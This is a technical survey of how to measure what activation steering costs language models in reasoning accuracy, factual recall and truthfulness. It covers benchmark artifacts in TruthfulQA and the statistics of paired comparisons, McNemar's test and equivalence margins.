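Cai and colleagues targeted reasoning itself, trying to make models solve MATH-500 problems in fewer tokens without losing accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, three steering methods shortened the reasoning by 19% to 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to between 30.6% and 33.8%. Asking the model to be brief shortened the reasoning by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%, so shorter reasoning alone can't explain the larger loss under steering.

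An LLM judge checked answers that didn't match the reference exactly, so unusual formatting probably doesn't explain the loss either. Solutions with no final answer counted as wrong, which may explain some of the loss. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, steering hardly reduced accuracy, but it also shortened the reasoning by no more than about 3%.

Other studies steer models to try to improve their reasoning. Accuracy is then the target effect, so a drop in accuracy should be reported as a failed intervention rather than a capability cost. These studies are still useful for showing how reasoning goes wrong.

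*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered models towards different personas in different paragraphs of their reasoning. Its results show that testing one reasoning model is not enough to predict how steering will affect another. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers.

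*SelectTTRL* (2026) steered Qwen3 8B at several strengths. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 33.3% at α = 0.5, a gain of one problem out of 30, but fell at α = 1. On MATH-500, stronger steering clearly reduced accuracy. Some individual solutions are more informative than these totals. At α = 0.5, a solution that had repeated itself until it ran out of tokens became short and correct. At α = −0.5, a previously correct solution got stuck on an unfinished step. In another case, the model picked the wrong corner of a triangle, an error that can leave the text just as fluent.

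Total accuracy can hide the errors steering introduces, because the answers it corrects offset the ones it spoils. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes early experiments in which steering did both. In response, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get wrong, and steered only on those. An evaluation should report how many answers steering corrects and how many it spoils. If it corrects 12 answers out of 100 and spoils 10, accuracy rises by only 2 points.

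### Finding the step that went wrong

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. Individual steps are easiest to check when a program can do it. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a game where it has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it could multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. A step can be correct arithmetic and still lead to a dead end. If the model has only 500 and 75 left and adds them, it gets 575 and has no other numbers to turn that into 425. After every step, a program can check whether the target is still reachable.

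The researchers could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be right, but steering along the directions they found didn't reliably improve its answers. In one set of 256 problems, the most successful settings corrected five wrong answers and made three or four right answers wrong. Steering at more points in each solution changed more answers, mainly for the worse, which fits the idea that each added intervention is another chance to cause an error. The model is tiny and writes only arithmetic, so these results may not carry over to chatbots.

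*From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)* found no such effect when steering a model along a direction that separates cases in which an error carries through the reasoning from cases in which it doesn't. The error rate stayed flat across 11 strengths, with 66 examples of each of three types, and one type produced no errors in 726 attempts. Some directions evidently don't affect this kind of reasoning, at least at the layer and strengths tested.

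For reasoning in ordinary language, the researcher needs a person or an LLM judge. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, reduced the task to two questions: is any premise false, and does the conclusion follow from the premises? They steered five models towards the wrong answer on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The replies that changed from right to wrong fell into three groups:

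- **Confabulation.** A premise is false, but the conclusion follows. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then used this to justify the wrong answer.
- **Non-entailment.** The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.
- **Hallucination.** A premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow either. This became more common as the steering got stronger.

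The steered model's confabulated replies were dangerous because they were coherent. A reader who didn't know who Messi was would have no reason to doubt the argument. The steering was meant to produce wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how often steering for other purposes causes them.

Random vectors of the same length as the real one, and at right angles to it, also changed answers, though less often and least in the larger models. In a separate test on a reasoning model, neither the real nor the random vectors changed many answers. Reasoning models might be harder to divert, but this test covered only one model and one steering method.

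*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives a similar example from a different task, writing multiple-choice questions. In one case, the steered model kept the layout of a trigonometry question, but its options didn't fit the equation and it marked a wrong answer as correct.

A steering study can apply the two questions from Cox and colleagues to a sample of wrong solutions from both the steered and unsteered models. It should also record the first wrong step in each solution. An early error often makes later steps wrong too, so counting every wrong line would make a single mistake look like a general failure of reasoning.

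### Where fluency held up and where it fell

The studies differ in how much they reveal about fluency:

| Study | What got worse | Fluency or coherence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Performance Gap* | MMLU accuracy, by 17.8 and 12.1 points | Fell too |
| Bas and Novak | Relevance, compared with prompting | Fell too, compared with prompting |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | MMLU accuracy, by 16 points with fixed-target honesty steering; AlpacaEval win rate, to 0.06 with uniform toxicity steering | Mostly intact, but measured on other prompts |
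| Cox and colleagues | Premises and conclusions, when steering towards a wrong answer | Coherent in confabulated replies |
| Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 accuracy, by 17 to 20 points in Llama | Not measured in the brevity test |

The third row is the best evidence of a hidden loss, but its accuracy and coherence scores come from different replies. A more direct test would score the same solutions on both measures. Suppose a researcher gives 200 problems to the steered and unsteered models, and on 150 of them both models' solutions get full marks for fluency. If the unsteered model solves 120 of those 150 and the steered model solves 96, accuracy has fallen from 80% to 64% even though all of these solutions got full marks for fluency. Comparing the models on the same 150 problems matters because the steered model's fluent solutions might otherwise come mostly from easier problems.

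## Testing factual knowledge and truthfulness

Suppose a researcher asks who painted the Mona Lisa. The unsteered model answers Leonardo da Vinci, and the steered model doesn't. Three different failures could produce this result:

- The fact is no longer represented. Nothing in the steered model's activations points to Leonardo, so rewording the question won't help.
- The fact is represented but not stated. The activations still carry the answer, but the model writes "Caravaggio" or "an Italian painter".
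- The model declines to answer. It replies that it isn't sure, although its best guess would have been right.

The weights are unchanged, so a "lost" fact is unavailable only while the intervention is running. The difference between the three failures still matters to anyone using the steered model, because a line in the prompt may fix needless caution, but no prompt will recover a fact that the activations don't carry.

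### Asking for one fact in several ways

A closed-book question asks for a fact without supplying a text or a list of options. A model that answers wrongly has failed to recall the fact but may still have it stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 unmodified models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They tested storage by giving the model the original passage up to the missing name and having it continue, or by asking a question right after the passage. They tested recall with four short questions, without the passage. Two followed the order in which Wikipedia gives the fact, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at that club. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted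 as stored if the model passed either passage test, and as known only if it passed all four short questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the stricter rule for recall, which a model fails if it gets even one wording of a question wrong. Failing a closed-book question is still weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

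Multiple-choice questions test recognition, which can remain intact when recall fails. The models in this study were worse at recalling answers to reversed questions, but no worse at picking them from a list. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a larger gap between recall and recognition in a model fine-tuned on one subject. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of closed-book trivia questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, stayed stable or slightly improved. This result comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights, rather than from steering, but a steering study that relied on MMLU could miss the same kind of loss.

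TriviaQA and MMLU also ask about different things. It is better to test the same facts in several ways, choosing facts for which the unsteered model passes every test:

| What the steered model does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Misses the short question but completes the passage | The fact is still represented, and the model has trouble recalling it |
| Misses both but picks the answer from a list | The model can still recognise the answer, or is ruling out the other options |
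| Declines the short question but is right when told to guess | The model has become more cautious |
| Fails every test | The fact may be gone, or the intervention may block the answer wherever it comes up |

Asking the same question many times doesn't resolve the last case. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes unmodified models whose internal signals rank the right answer perfectly, but which are very unlikely to write it even once over many attempts.

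To grade free-form answers, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, recommend giving a language model the reference answer and asking only whether the reply matches it. They tested this on mathematics problems, which a program can grade correctly, and measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V3, a large model, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

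A reply can contain the expected answer and still make false claims. For example, "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1820" has the right name but the wrong date. Asking for short answers avoids most of this problem, but evaluating longer replies requires checking each claim.

### When a model can't say the name

An experiment on Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English, shows how an intervention can remove a fact from a reply but still leave a coherent sentence. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used a "lens", a tool that turns the activations partway through a model into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores suggest which words the model is close to producing. The lens also gives a direction for each token, and the researchers ablated some of these directions at every position in layers 19 to 29.

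On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, ablating the direction of the correct answer removed that answer from 99 replies. Ablating a random direction removed it from 3, but this is a weak control because a random direction usually accounts for little of the activation.

The sentences stayed well formed up to the missing name. One reply said that the *Divine Comedy* "was written by an Italian author named Italian". A judge might lower the score slightly for the odd wording, but probably no more than for a harmless slip, even though the reply no longer answers the question.

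The model still wrote in its replies that the author was Italian, which suggests that it had not forgotten the 99 facts, even though the scores alone could give that impression. The ablation targeted the word "Dante" itself, and Davide and Collovà present the result as a check that their tool removes what it is supposed to. A researcher could test whether the model still knows the fact by leaving the ablation on and asking in which city the author of the *Divine Comedy* was born, since the model can answer "Florence" without using the word "Dante". A multiple-choice question would be a worse test, because the ablation also acts on the prompt and would weaken any option that names him.

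The same study has examples of facts that a model holds but doesn't state, even without an intervention. The researchers put a false version of each of 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. When a question presupposed the falsehood, as in a request for the population of London, the capital of France, the model answered without correcting it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the 25 wrong, depending on the wording.

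The lens ranked the correct word among its top ten in 25 of the 29 errors. Davide and Collovà call these answers "suppressed". Ablating the direction of the false word corrected 11 of the 25, according to two people who didn't know which replies came from which condition. It also made three replies worse. Ablating a random direction, or the direction of an unrelated word or the correct word, corrected none. Ablating the correct word is the most useful control because it changed 12 of the 25 replies without correcting any, so disturbing the model isn't enough to correct its errors.

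The evidence for the label "suppressed" is weaker. "Paris" might rank in the top ten only because the prompt mentions France, even if nothing in the model represents that London isn't the capital. The study doesn't report the lens's false-alarm rate, which is how often it marks a word as known when the model lacks that knowledge. The lens also handles only single-token answers, and Davide and Collovà warn that failing to find a word doesn't prove it is absent.

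### What a probe cannot prove

A researcher can train a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then check whether the probe still can when the model is steered. If it can, the activations still contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Davide and Collovà trained probes on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, half with a true premise and half with a false one. The best probe, at layer 10, was right 77% of the time on facts it wasn't trained on, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged 18 of the model's 29 errors, but also 4 of 20 prompts that contained no falsehood. At that false alarm rate, a positive result is weak evidence about any single reply.

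They then ablated the probe's direction on the 25 suppressed prompts. This restored none of the correct answers and changed only three replies. They conclude that a probe can read information that doesn't control the model's output. They may well be right, but their test was hard for the probe to pass. They ablated the direction in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate, instead of at layer 10, where the information was easiest to read. The direction also separates true premises from false ones in general, so there is no particular reason to expect that ablating it would bring back the name of one city.

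Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, have better evidence for a similar conclusion. They studied an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names a person, film or place unfamiliar to the model. Steering with this feature makes the model much more likely to respond that it can't answer. But when they set the feature only to values it takes on ordinary questions, the model's behaviour barely changed. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unfamiliar name into a matched question about a familiar one reproduced only a small part of the normal difference between the two. A separate refusal direction did have an effect at ordinary values, so the test was able to detect such effects. Strong steering with a feature can evidently produce a behaviour that the feature contributes little to in normal use.

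A failed probe is hard to interpret too. The information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear boundary can't separate. Steering may also have shifted the probe's scores directly, as with the grammar probes. Training a second probe on the steered model's activations and testing it on new facts would show whether the distinction is still there.

### Counting the replies that decline

An accuracy score counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood the same way, though they affect a user very differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, counts them separately. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave factually accurate replies 38.80% of the time, but Llama made things up in 30.00% of its replies and Gemma in 58.67%. Llama declined to answer in the remaining 31% or so, and Gemma in under 3%.

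Searching for "I don't know" would miss some replies that decline to answer. Che and Li count a reply as declining if it expresses uncertainty, claims to be unable to answer, refuses, or rejects the question's premise without giving an answer. They used a language model to label the replies. On 574 replies that two people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on replies that decline and replies that don't) was 0.94.

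Steering can move this rate in either direction. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can make a model answer when it should admit that it can't. By contrast, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy reduced a model's agreement with correct statements by 20%. It suggests, but does not test, that the vector may overlap with refusal instead of removing knowledge.

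*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the team behind the persona-vectors framework, reports a large drop in factual recall. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with each fact reworded as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on questions with new wording rose from about 6% to 93%. The training also made the model more likely to hallucinate, so the team steered it against hallucination at inference time. At the strength that returned hallucination to its original level, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%.

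The 56-point loss could include all three kinds of failure, because the judge recorded only whether an answer matched the fact. Some of the lost answers were probably refusals, since a vector meant to stop a model from inventing things may also stop it from stating what it has only just learned. But MMLU accuracy also fell substantially, so caution about new facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Recently learned facts may also be easier to disrupt than facts that appeared thousands of times in training, and this experiment can't show how well the model would recall older facts in a closed-book test.

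The team also tried steering during the fine-tuning and switching it off afterwards. This reduced hallucination to the same level and kept accuracy on the new facts at 79%, so most of the 56-point loss was avoidable.

A second run can separate caution from lost recall. Suppose a steered model declines 30 questions that the unsteered model answered correctly. The researcher asks those 30 again, with the steering still on and an instruction to give a best guess. If the model gets 27 right, it has become more cautious but can still recall most of the facts. If it gets only 3 right, the steering has impaired its recall. The unsteered model should answer the same questions with the same instruction, in case the wording affects accuracy.

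### The weaknesses of multiple-choice TruthfulQA

A model can also know a fact but repeat a popular false belief instead. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for this. In the main version, models write free answers, and people or a trained model grade them. The grader has to rate how informative each answer is as well as how truthful, because an answer that makes no claims contains no falsehood. Many studies use a multiple-choice version instead, which needs no grader but has several faults.

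The original multiple-choice version has one correct option and several wrong ones, and the wrong ones often paraphrase each other. For example, one question is about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Three of the four options are drugs or marijuana in different words, and the fourth, correct option is the loss of innocence in children. A test-taker who has never heard the song can answer correctly by picking the odd one out.

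The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, which argues that past scores are probably still valid, partly because nearly all models did better with two options than with more, so the extra options don't seem to have helped. This is weak support, because guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and 20% or less with five or six, so models should do better on the new version whether or not they had exploited the old one.

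The answers in the two-option version still contain clues to which one is correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative and hedging words they contain. Without the questions, it picked out correct answers 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% when the count of negative words was left out. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on half of the answer pairs, also without the questions, and it scored 83% on the other half. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the same approach scored 39%.

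These results show that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary model relies on them. Negative answers are also often right, because the truthful reply to a question about a myth tends to be "No" or "Nothing happens".

The clues matter in a steering study even if the unsteered model doesn't use them. A vector that makes a model more likely to say "no" could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more truthful, and a vector for enthusiastic agreement could lower the score without removing any factual knowledge. When a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a change too small to show up in KL divergence can reverse its choice. A simple check is to run the steered and unsteered models on the answer pairs with the questions hidden. If steering shifts the scores about as much without the questions as with them, it has probably changed which style of answer the model tends to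 choose.

Namjoo and colleagues also offer a cleaned set of 476 of TruthfulQA's original 790 pairs, on which their classifier does barely better than chance. The cleaned set removes the clues they measured, but others may remain. HaluEval, a test of spotting invented answers, has a similar problem. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, so a model steered to prefer short answers could seem to have become better at detecting falsehoods.

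### Adding and ablating a "truth" direction

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used TruthfulQA to find a direction for truth and then tested what happened when they added or ablated it. They didn't intervene while the model ran. They fine-tuned two models to forget certain hazardous knowledge, and the training pushed the activations on that material along the truth direction or removed their component along it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about steering. These are the scores on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA and on MMLU:

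| Training | Zephyr 7B, TruthfulQA | Zephyr 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 58.4 | 28.2 | 59.6 |
| Truth direction added | 44.9 | 54.9 | 34.1 | 53.0 |
| Random direction added | 38.4 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| Truth direction ablated | 26.1 | 52.0 | 24.1 | 50.2 |
| Random direction ablated | 38.6 | 57.7 | 28.4 | 58.7 |

Adding the truth direction raised TruthfulQA scores by 5.9 points in both models, while adding a random direction hardly changed them. MMLU scores fell by similar amounts with either direction, so most of that loss seems to come from the training in general.

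Ablating the truth direction lowered scores on both tests. In Zephyr, TruthfulQA fell by 12.9 points and MMLU by 6.4. In Mistral, TruthfulQA fell by 4.1 points and MMLU by 9.4. The random version lowered MMLU by less than one point, but it also removed little of the models' knowledge of the hazardous material. The extra MMLU loss could therefore be a side effect of removing that knowledge, with no special connection to truth.

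It is also unclear how much the direction represents truth. Dang and colleagues found it by training a probe on half of the TruthfulQA answers, which differ in negative words and hedging as well as accuracy, so part of the direction may reflect that style. Their free-answer test doesn't resolve this, because they scored replies by how many words and phrases they shared with reference answers. In Zephyr, ablating a random direction improved two of the four overlap scores more than adding the truth direction did. Having someone grade the same answers for truth, or finding the direction from a different set of facts, would be more convincing.

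### Benchmarks that seem to hold steady

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that ablating a refusal direction left scores on MMLU, school science questions and math word problems mostly close to normal, but lowered scores on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA score fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each of five families. They suggest that the benchmark's questions come close to topics that models tend to refuse, including conspiracies and stereotypes. The drop may reflect a change in how the models respond to these topics rather than a loss of factual knowledge.

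Steady scores need checking as well. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, ran MMLU and TriviaQA on six models steered towards and away from three behaviours. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with the largest changes typically below 5%. Their own results are less reassuring:

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change | TriviaQA, unsteered | Largest change |
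|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 3.2 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 1.5 | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 8.5 | 47.0 | 3.7 |

Ten of the 12 largest changes are smaller than 5 points. But Llama's MMLU score fell in all six steered conditions. The largest drop, 8.5 points, was about a quarter of its original margin over random guessing.

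Qwen 7B's 12.3-point change was an increase, and its score rose in five of the six conditions. Steering towards or away from such different behaviours is unlikely to have given the model new knowledge. Its unsteered score is oddly low, far below that of the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The scoring may have missed many of the unsteered model's correct answers, and steering may have changed the format of the answers so that more were counted as correct.

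The results that show zero change are no stronger as evidence. Gemma scored 22.0 on MMLU in every condition, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could show almost no loss. Each of the four Qwen models got exactly the same TriviaQA score in all six steered conditions as it did without steering. Even harmless steering would normally change a few answers out of thousands, so the steering may not have been applied during this test. A positive control on TriviaQA would show whether it was.

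## Deciding whether a measured drop is real

Many studies report that steering caused "no significant change" in a benchmark score, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the one measured. The true loss could still be large if the benchmark has too few questions to detect it.

### What 200 questions can show

Suppose an unsteered model answers one set of 200 questions and a steered model answers another set of 200, and both get about 85% right. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For an accuracy p measured on n questions,

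SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 2.5 points here. The difference between two separate scores has a larger standard error, √(2.5² + 2.5²) or about 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments.

If the steered model scores 3 points lower, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point loss to a 4-point gain. The drop is not statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a loss that would make the model much less useful.

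### Asking both models the same questions

Much of this uncertainty comes from the possibility that one model got easier questions. Giving both models the same questions removes it. Suppose they answer the same 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Steered model right | Steered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model right | 790 | 60 |
| Unsteered model wrong | 30 | 120 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. The 910 questions on which the models agree don't contribute to the drop. It comes from the 90 reversals, of which b = 60 went from right to wrong and c = 30 from wrong to right:

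drop = (b − c) / n = 30 / 1,000 = 3 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √89.1 / 1,000 = 0.94 points

Pairing the scores by question gives a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.85 points, which is good evidence of a loss. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions would widen the interval to −0.25 to 6.25 points, which includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free", since pairing needs no extra answers from either model.

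McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If steering had no effect on accuracy, a reversal would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 90 = 10

Values above 3.84 count as significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if steering had no effect, is about 0.0016. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version that calculates the chance of at least 60 heads in 90 coin tosses, which is about 0.001. A one-sided test is more sensitive to losses, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing which way the score moved.

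The interval formula is unreliable for small tests. If a steered model gets the same questions right and wrong as the unsteered one on a 50-question test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although steering could still reverse up to about 6% of answers on similar questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that such formulas usually make error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends other methods instead.

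### The same drop with few or many reversals

A 3-point drop on 1,000 questions can come from very different numbers of reversals:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 95% interval for the drop, in points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.15 to 4.85 | 10 |
| 150 | 120 | −0.2 to 6.2 | 3.3 |

The last row has about as many reversals as we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, so pairing hardly narrows the interval. The drop isn't significant, even though steering changed the result on 27% of the questions.

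An unchanged score can hide reversals too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed versions of them. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

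The share of results that reverse doesn't show how much accuracy was lost. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit variants of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, and about 9% of results reversed in each. Accuracy rose by 0.04 points in one variant and fell by 0.79 points in the other, and only the fall was significant.

Some reversals also happen without any intervention. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of results reversed, because small rounding differences can change which token the model picks. Moving the model to other hardware or software reversed 2.4% to 2.8%. A steering study should therefore run the unsteered model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test in its method.

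### Showing that a loss is small enough

To claim that steering does no important harm, a researcher has to rule out an important loss, which can be done with equivalence testing. Before running the test, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest loss that would not matter. The test supports the claim only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the steered and unsteered scores lies inside the margin on both sides.

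The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests for a loss as large as the margin and the other for an equally large gain. A researcher who cares only about losses can use just the upper end of the interval.

In the example with 60 and 30 reversals, the 90% interval is 1.45 to 4.55 points, so steering fails with a margin of 3 points. The loss is probably real, but it could be smaller or larger than 3 points. Testing on more questions would not help if the measured drop stayed at 3, because the interval would always extend past the margin.

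Now suppose accuracy drops by only half a point, with 4.5% of answers going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. On 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the loss is −1.0 to 2.0 points, which passes. On 200 questions it is −2.9 to 3.9, which fails. The drop isn't significant in either case, but only the 1,000-question test shows that the loss is under 3 points.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but all four passed the equivalence test because the differences were at most 4.8 points. A 10-point margin would be very wide for a steering study, since a 5-point loss could count as equivalent.

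### Bhandari and Wade's intervals

Bhandari and Wade set a margin of 3 points for their study of steering in compressed models. They called a result "Equivalent" if the 90% interval lay inside the margin, "Meaningfully Worse" if it lay entirely above 3 points, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. These are some of the results for sentiment steering, where a negative number means that steering cost the compressed model less accuracy than it cost the 16-bit one:

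| Comparison with 16-bit weights | Difference in capability cost, in points | 90% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, three models combined | −1.0 | −2.6 to 0.7 | Equivalent |
| 4 bits, three models combined | −1.7 | −6.7 to 3.3 | Inconclusive |
| 8 bits, Mistral only | −2.4 | −7.0 to 2.2 | Inconclusive |
| 4 bits, Mistral only | −8.0 | −13.5 to −2.4 | Inconclusive |

The first row shows only that 8-bit compression made little difference to the drop caused by steering, not that steering is harmless. The drop was 2 to 5 points in the 16-bit models, and Bhandari and Wade give no interval for it. An estimated drop of 5 points would fail a 3-point margin however narrow its interval.

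They present even the "Equivalent" result as descriptive, because it covers three combinations of model and behaviour and their plan called for 12. The plan relied on combining models because a single model had almost no chance of passing. With 200 questions, and answers to 10% of them changing between right and wrong, the 90% interval for one drop in capability is about ±3.7 points, and comparing two drops adds more uncertainty.

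### Choosing the margin

A margin should depend on the consequences of the extra mistakes. At 85% accuracy, a 3-point loss raises the number of wrong answers from 15 to 18 per hundred, an increase of a fifth. At 98%, the same loss raises it from 2 to 5, more than double. A 3-point loss may be too much if the model's answers are steps in a longer task, since it can become a 19-point loss over eight steps.

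Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because raters usually disagreed by more than that. Disagreement between raters shows what a study can measure reliably, but a loss as large as that disagreement could still matter to users.

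Small changes to a margin can reverse the conclusion, so the margin has to be chosen before the test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared versions of a language model by their prediction loss and found five of ten pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten with a margin of 0.03. Repeating the test with a stricter margin is a useful check, and *Response drift* did this with a margin of 3 points. A result that passes will always pass again with a wider margin, so repeating the test that way adds nothing.

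Few developers set a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

### How many questions to ask

The number of questions needed depends on the margin m and on r, the share of questions that reverse. Singh's formula, for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × r / m²

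The 80% applies only to ruling out a loss. The chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain is about 60%, and raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions. For MMLU, where a typical compressed model reversed 14% of results, the numbers are:

| Margin | Questions to rule out a loss | Questions to rule out a loss and a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 | about 1,330 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
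| 1 point | 8,656 | about 12,000 |

If steering really lowers the score by 1 point, only 2 points separate the true loss from a 3-point margin. Ruling out a 3-point loss then takes as many questions as ruling out a 2-point loss would if steering caused no loss. Steering may also reverse more results than compression does, so researchers should measure the reversal rate r in a small pilot.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving compute by removing questions whose results are unlikely to reverse. They had an unmodified model answer 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each with mild random sampling, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included most of the reversals that compression caused. But steering might break answers that are stable under mild sampling. The loss in points will also be larger on the reduced set than on the full benchmark.

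Singh recommends reporting the margin, the paired test, the reversals, the required number of questions and the result for every question. For the main example, the report could read: "Accuracy fell from 85% to 82% on 1,000 questions, with 60 answers newly wrong and 30 newly right. The 90% interval for the loss was 1.45 to 4.55 points, so steering did not meet the 3-point margin set in advance." The results for each question should go in a public file so that others can repeat the analysis.

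### Sampled answers and related questions

These formulas assume one answer to each of many unrelated questions. Real evaluations often have other sources of variation, and leaving them out makes the intervals too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

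A model that samples its replies may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest score difference between two models that would be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. That difference is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with a paired one, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

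For each question, the researcher should average the steered attempts and the unsteered attempts separately, then subtract the steered average from the unsteered one. The standard error of the drop is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. With eight attempts at each of 200 questions, n is 200, not 1,600.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging many attempts leaves a variance of 1/12 per question. At temperature zero, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, and the variance triples to 1/4. In Wang's results for a test of code reasoning,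 total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from the choice of questions, which averaging attempts can't reduce.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's analysis, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The same applies to a factual test with 20 wordings of each question, so the researcher should treat each fact as one unit.

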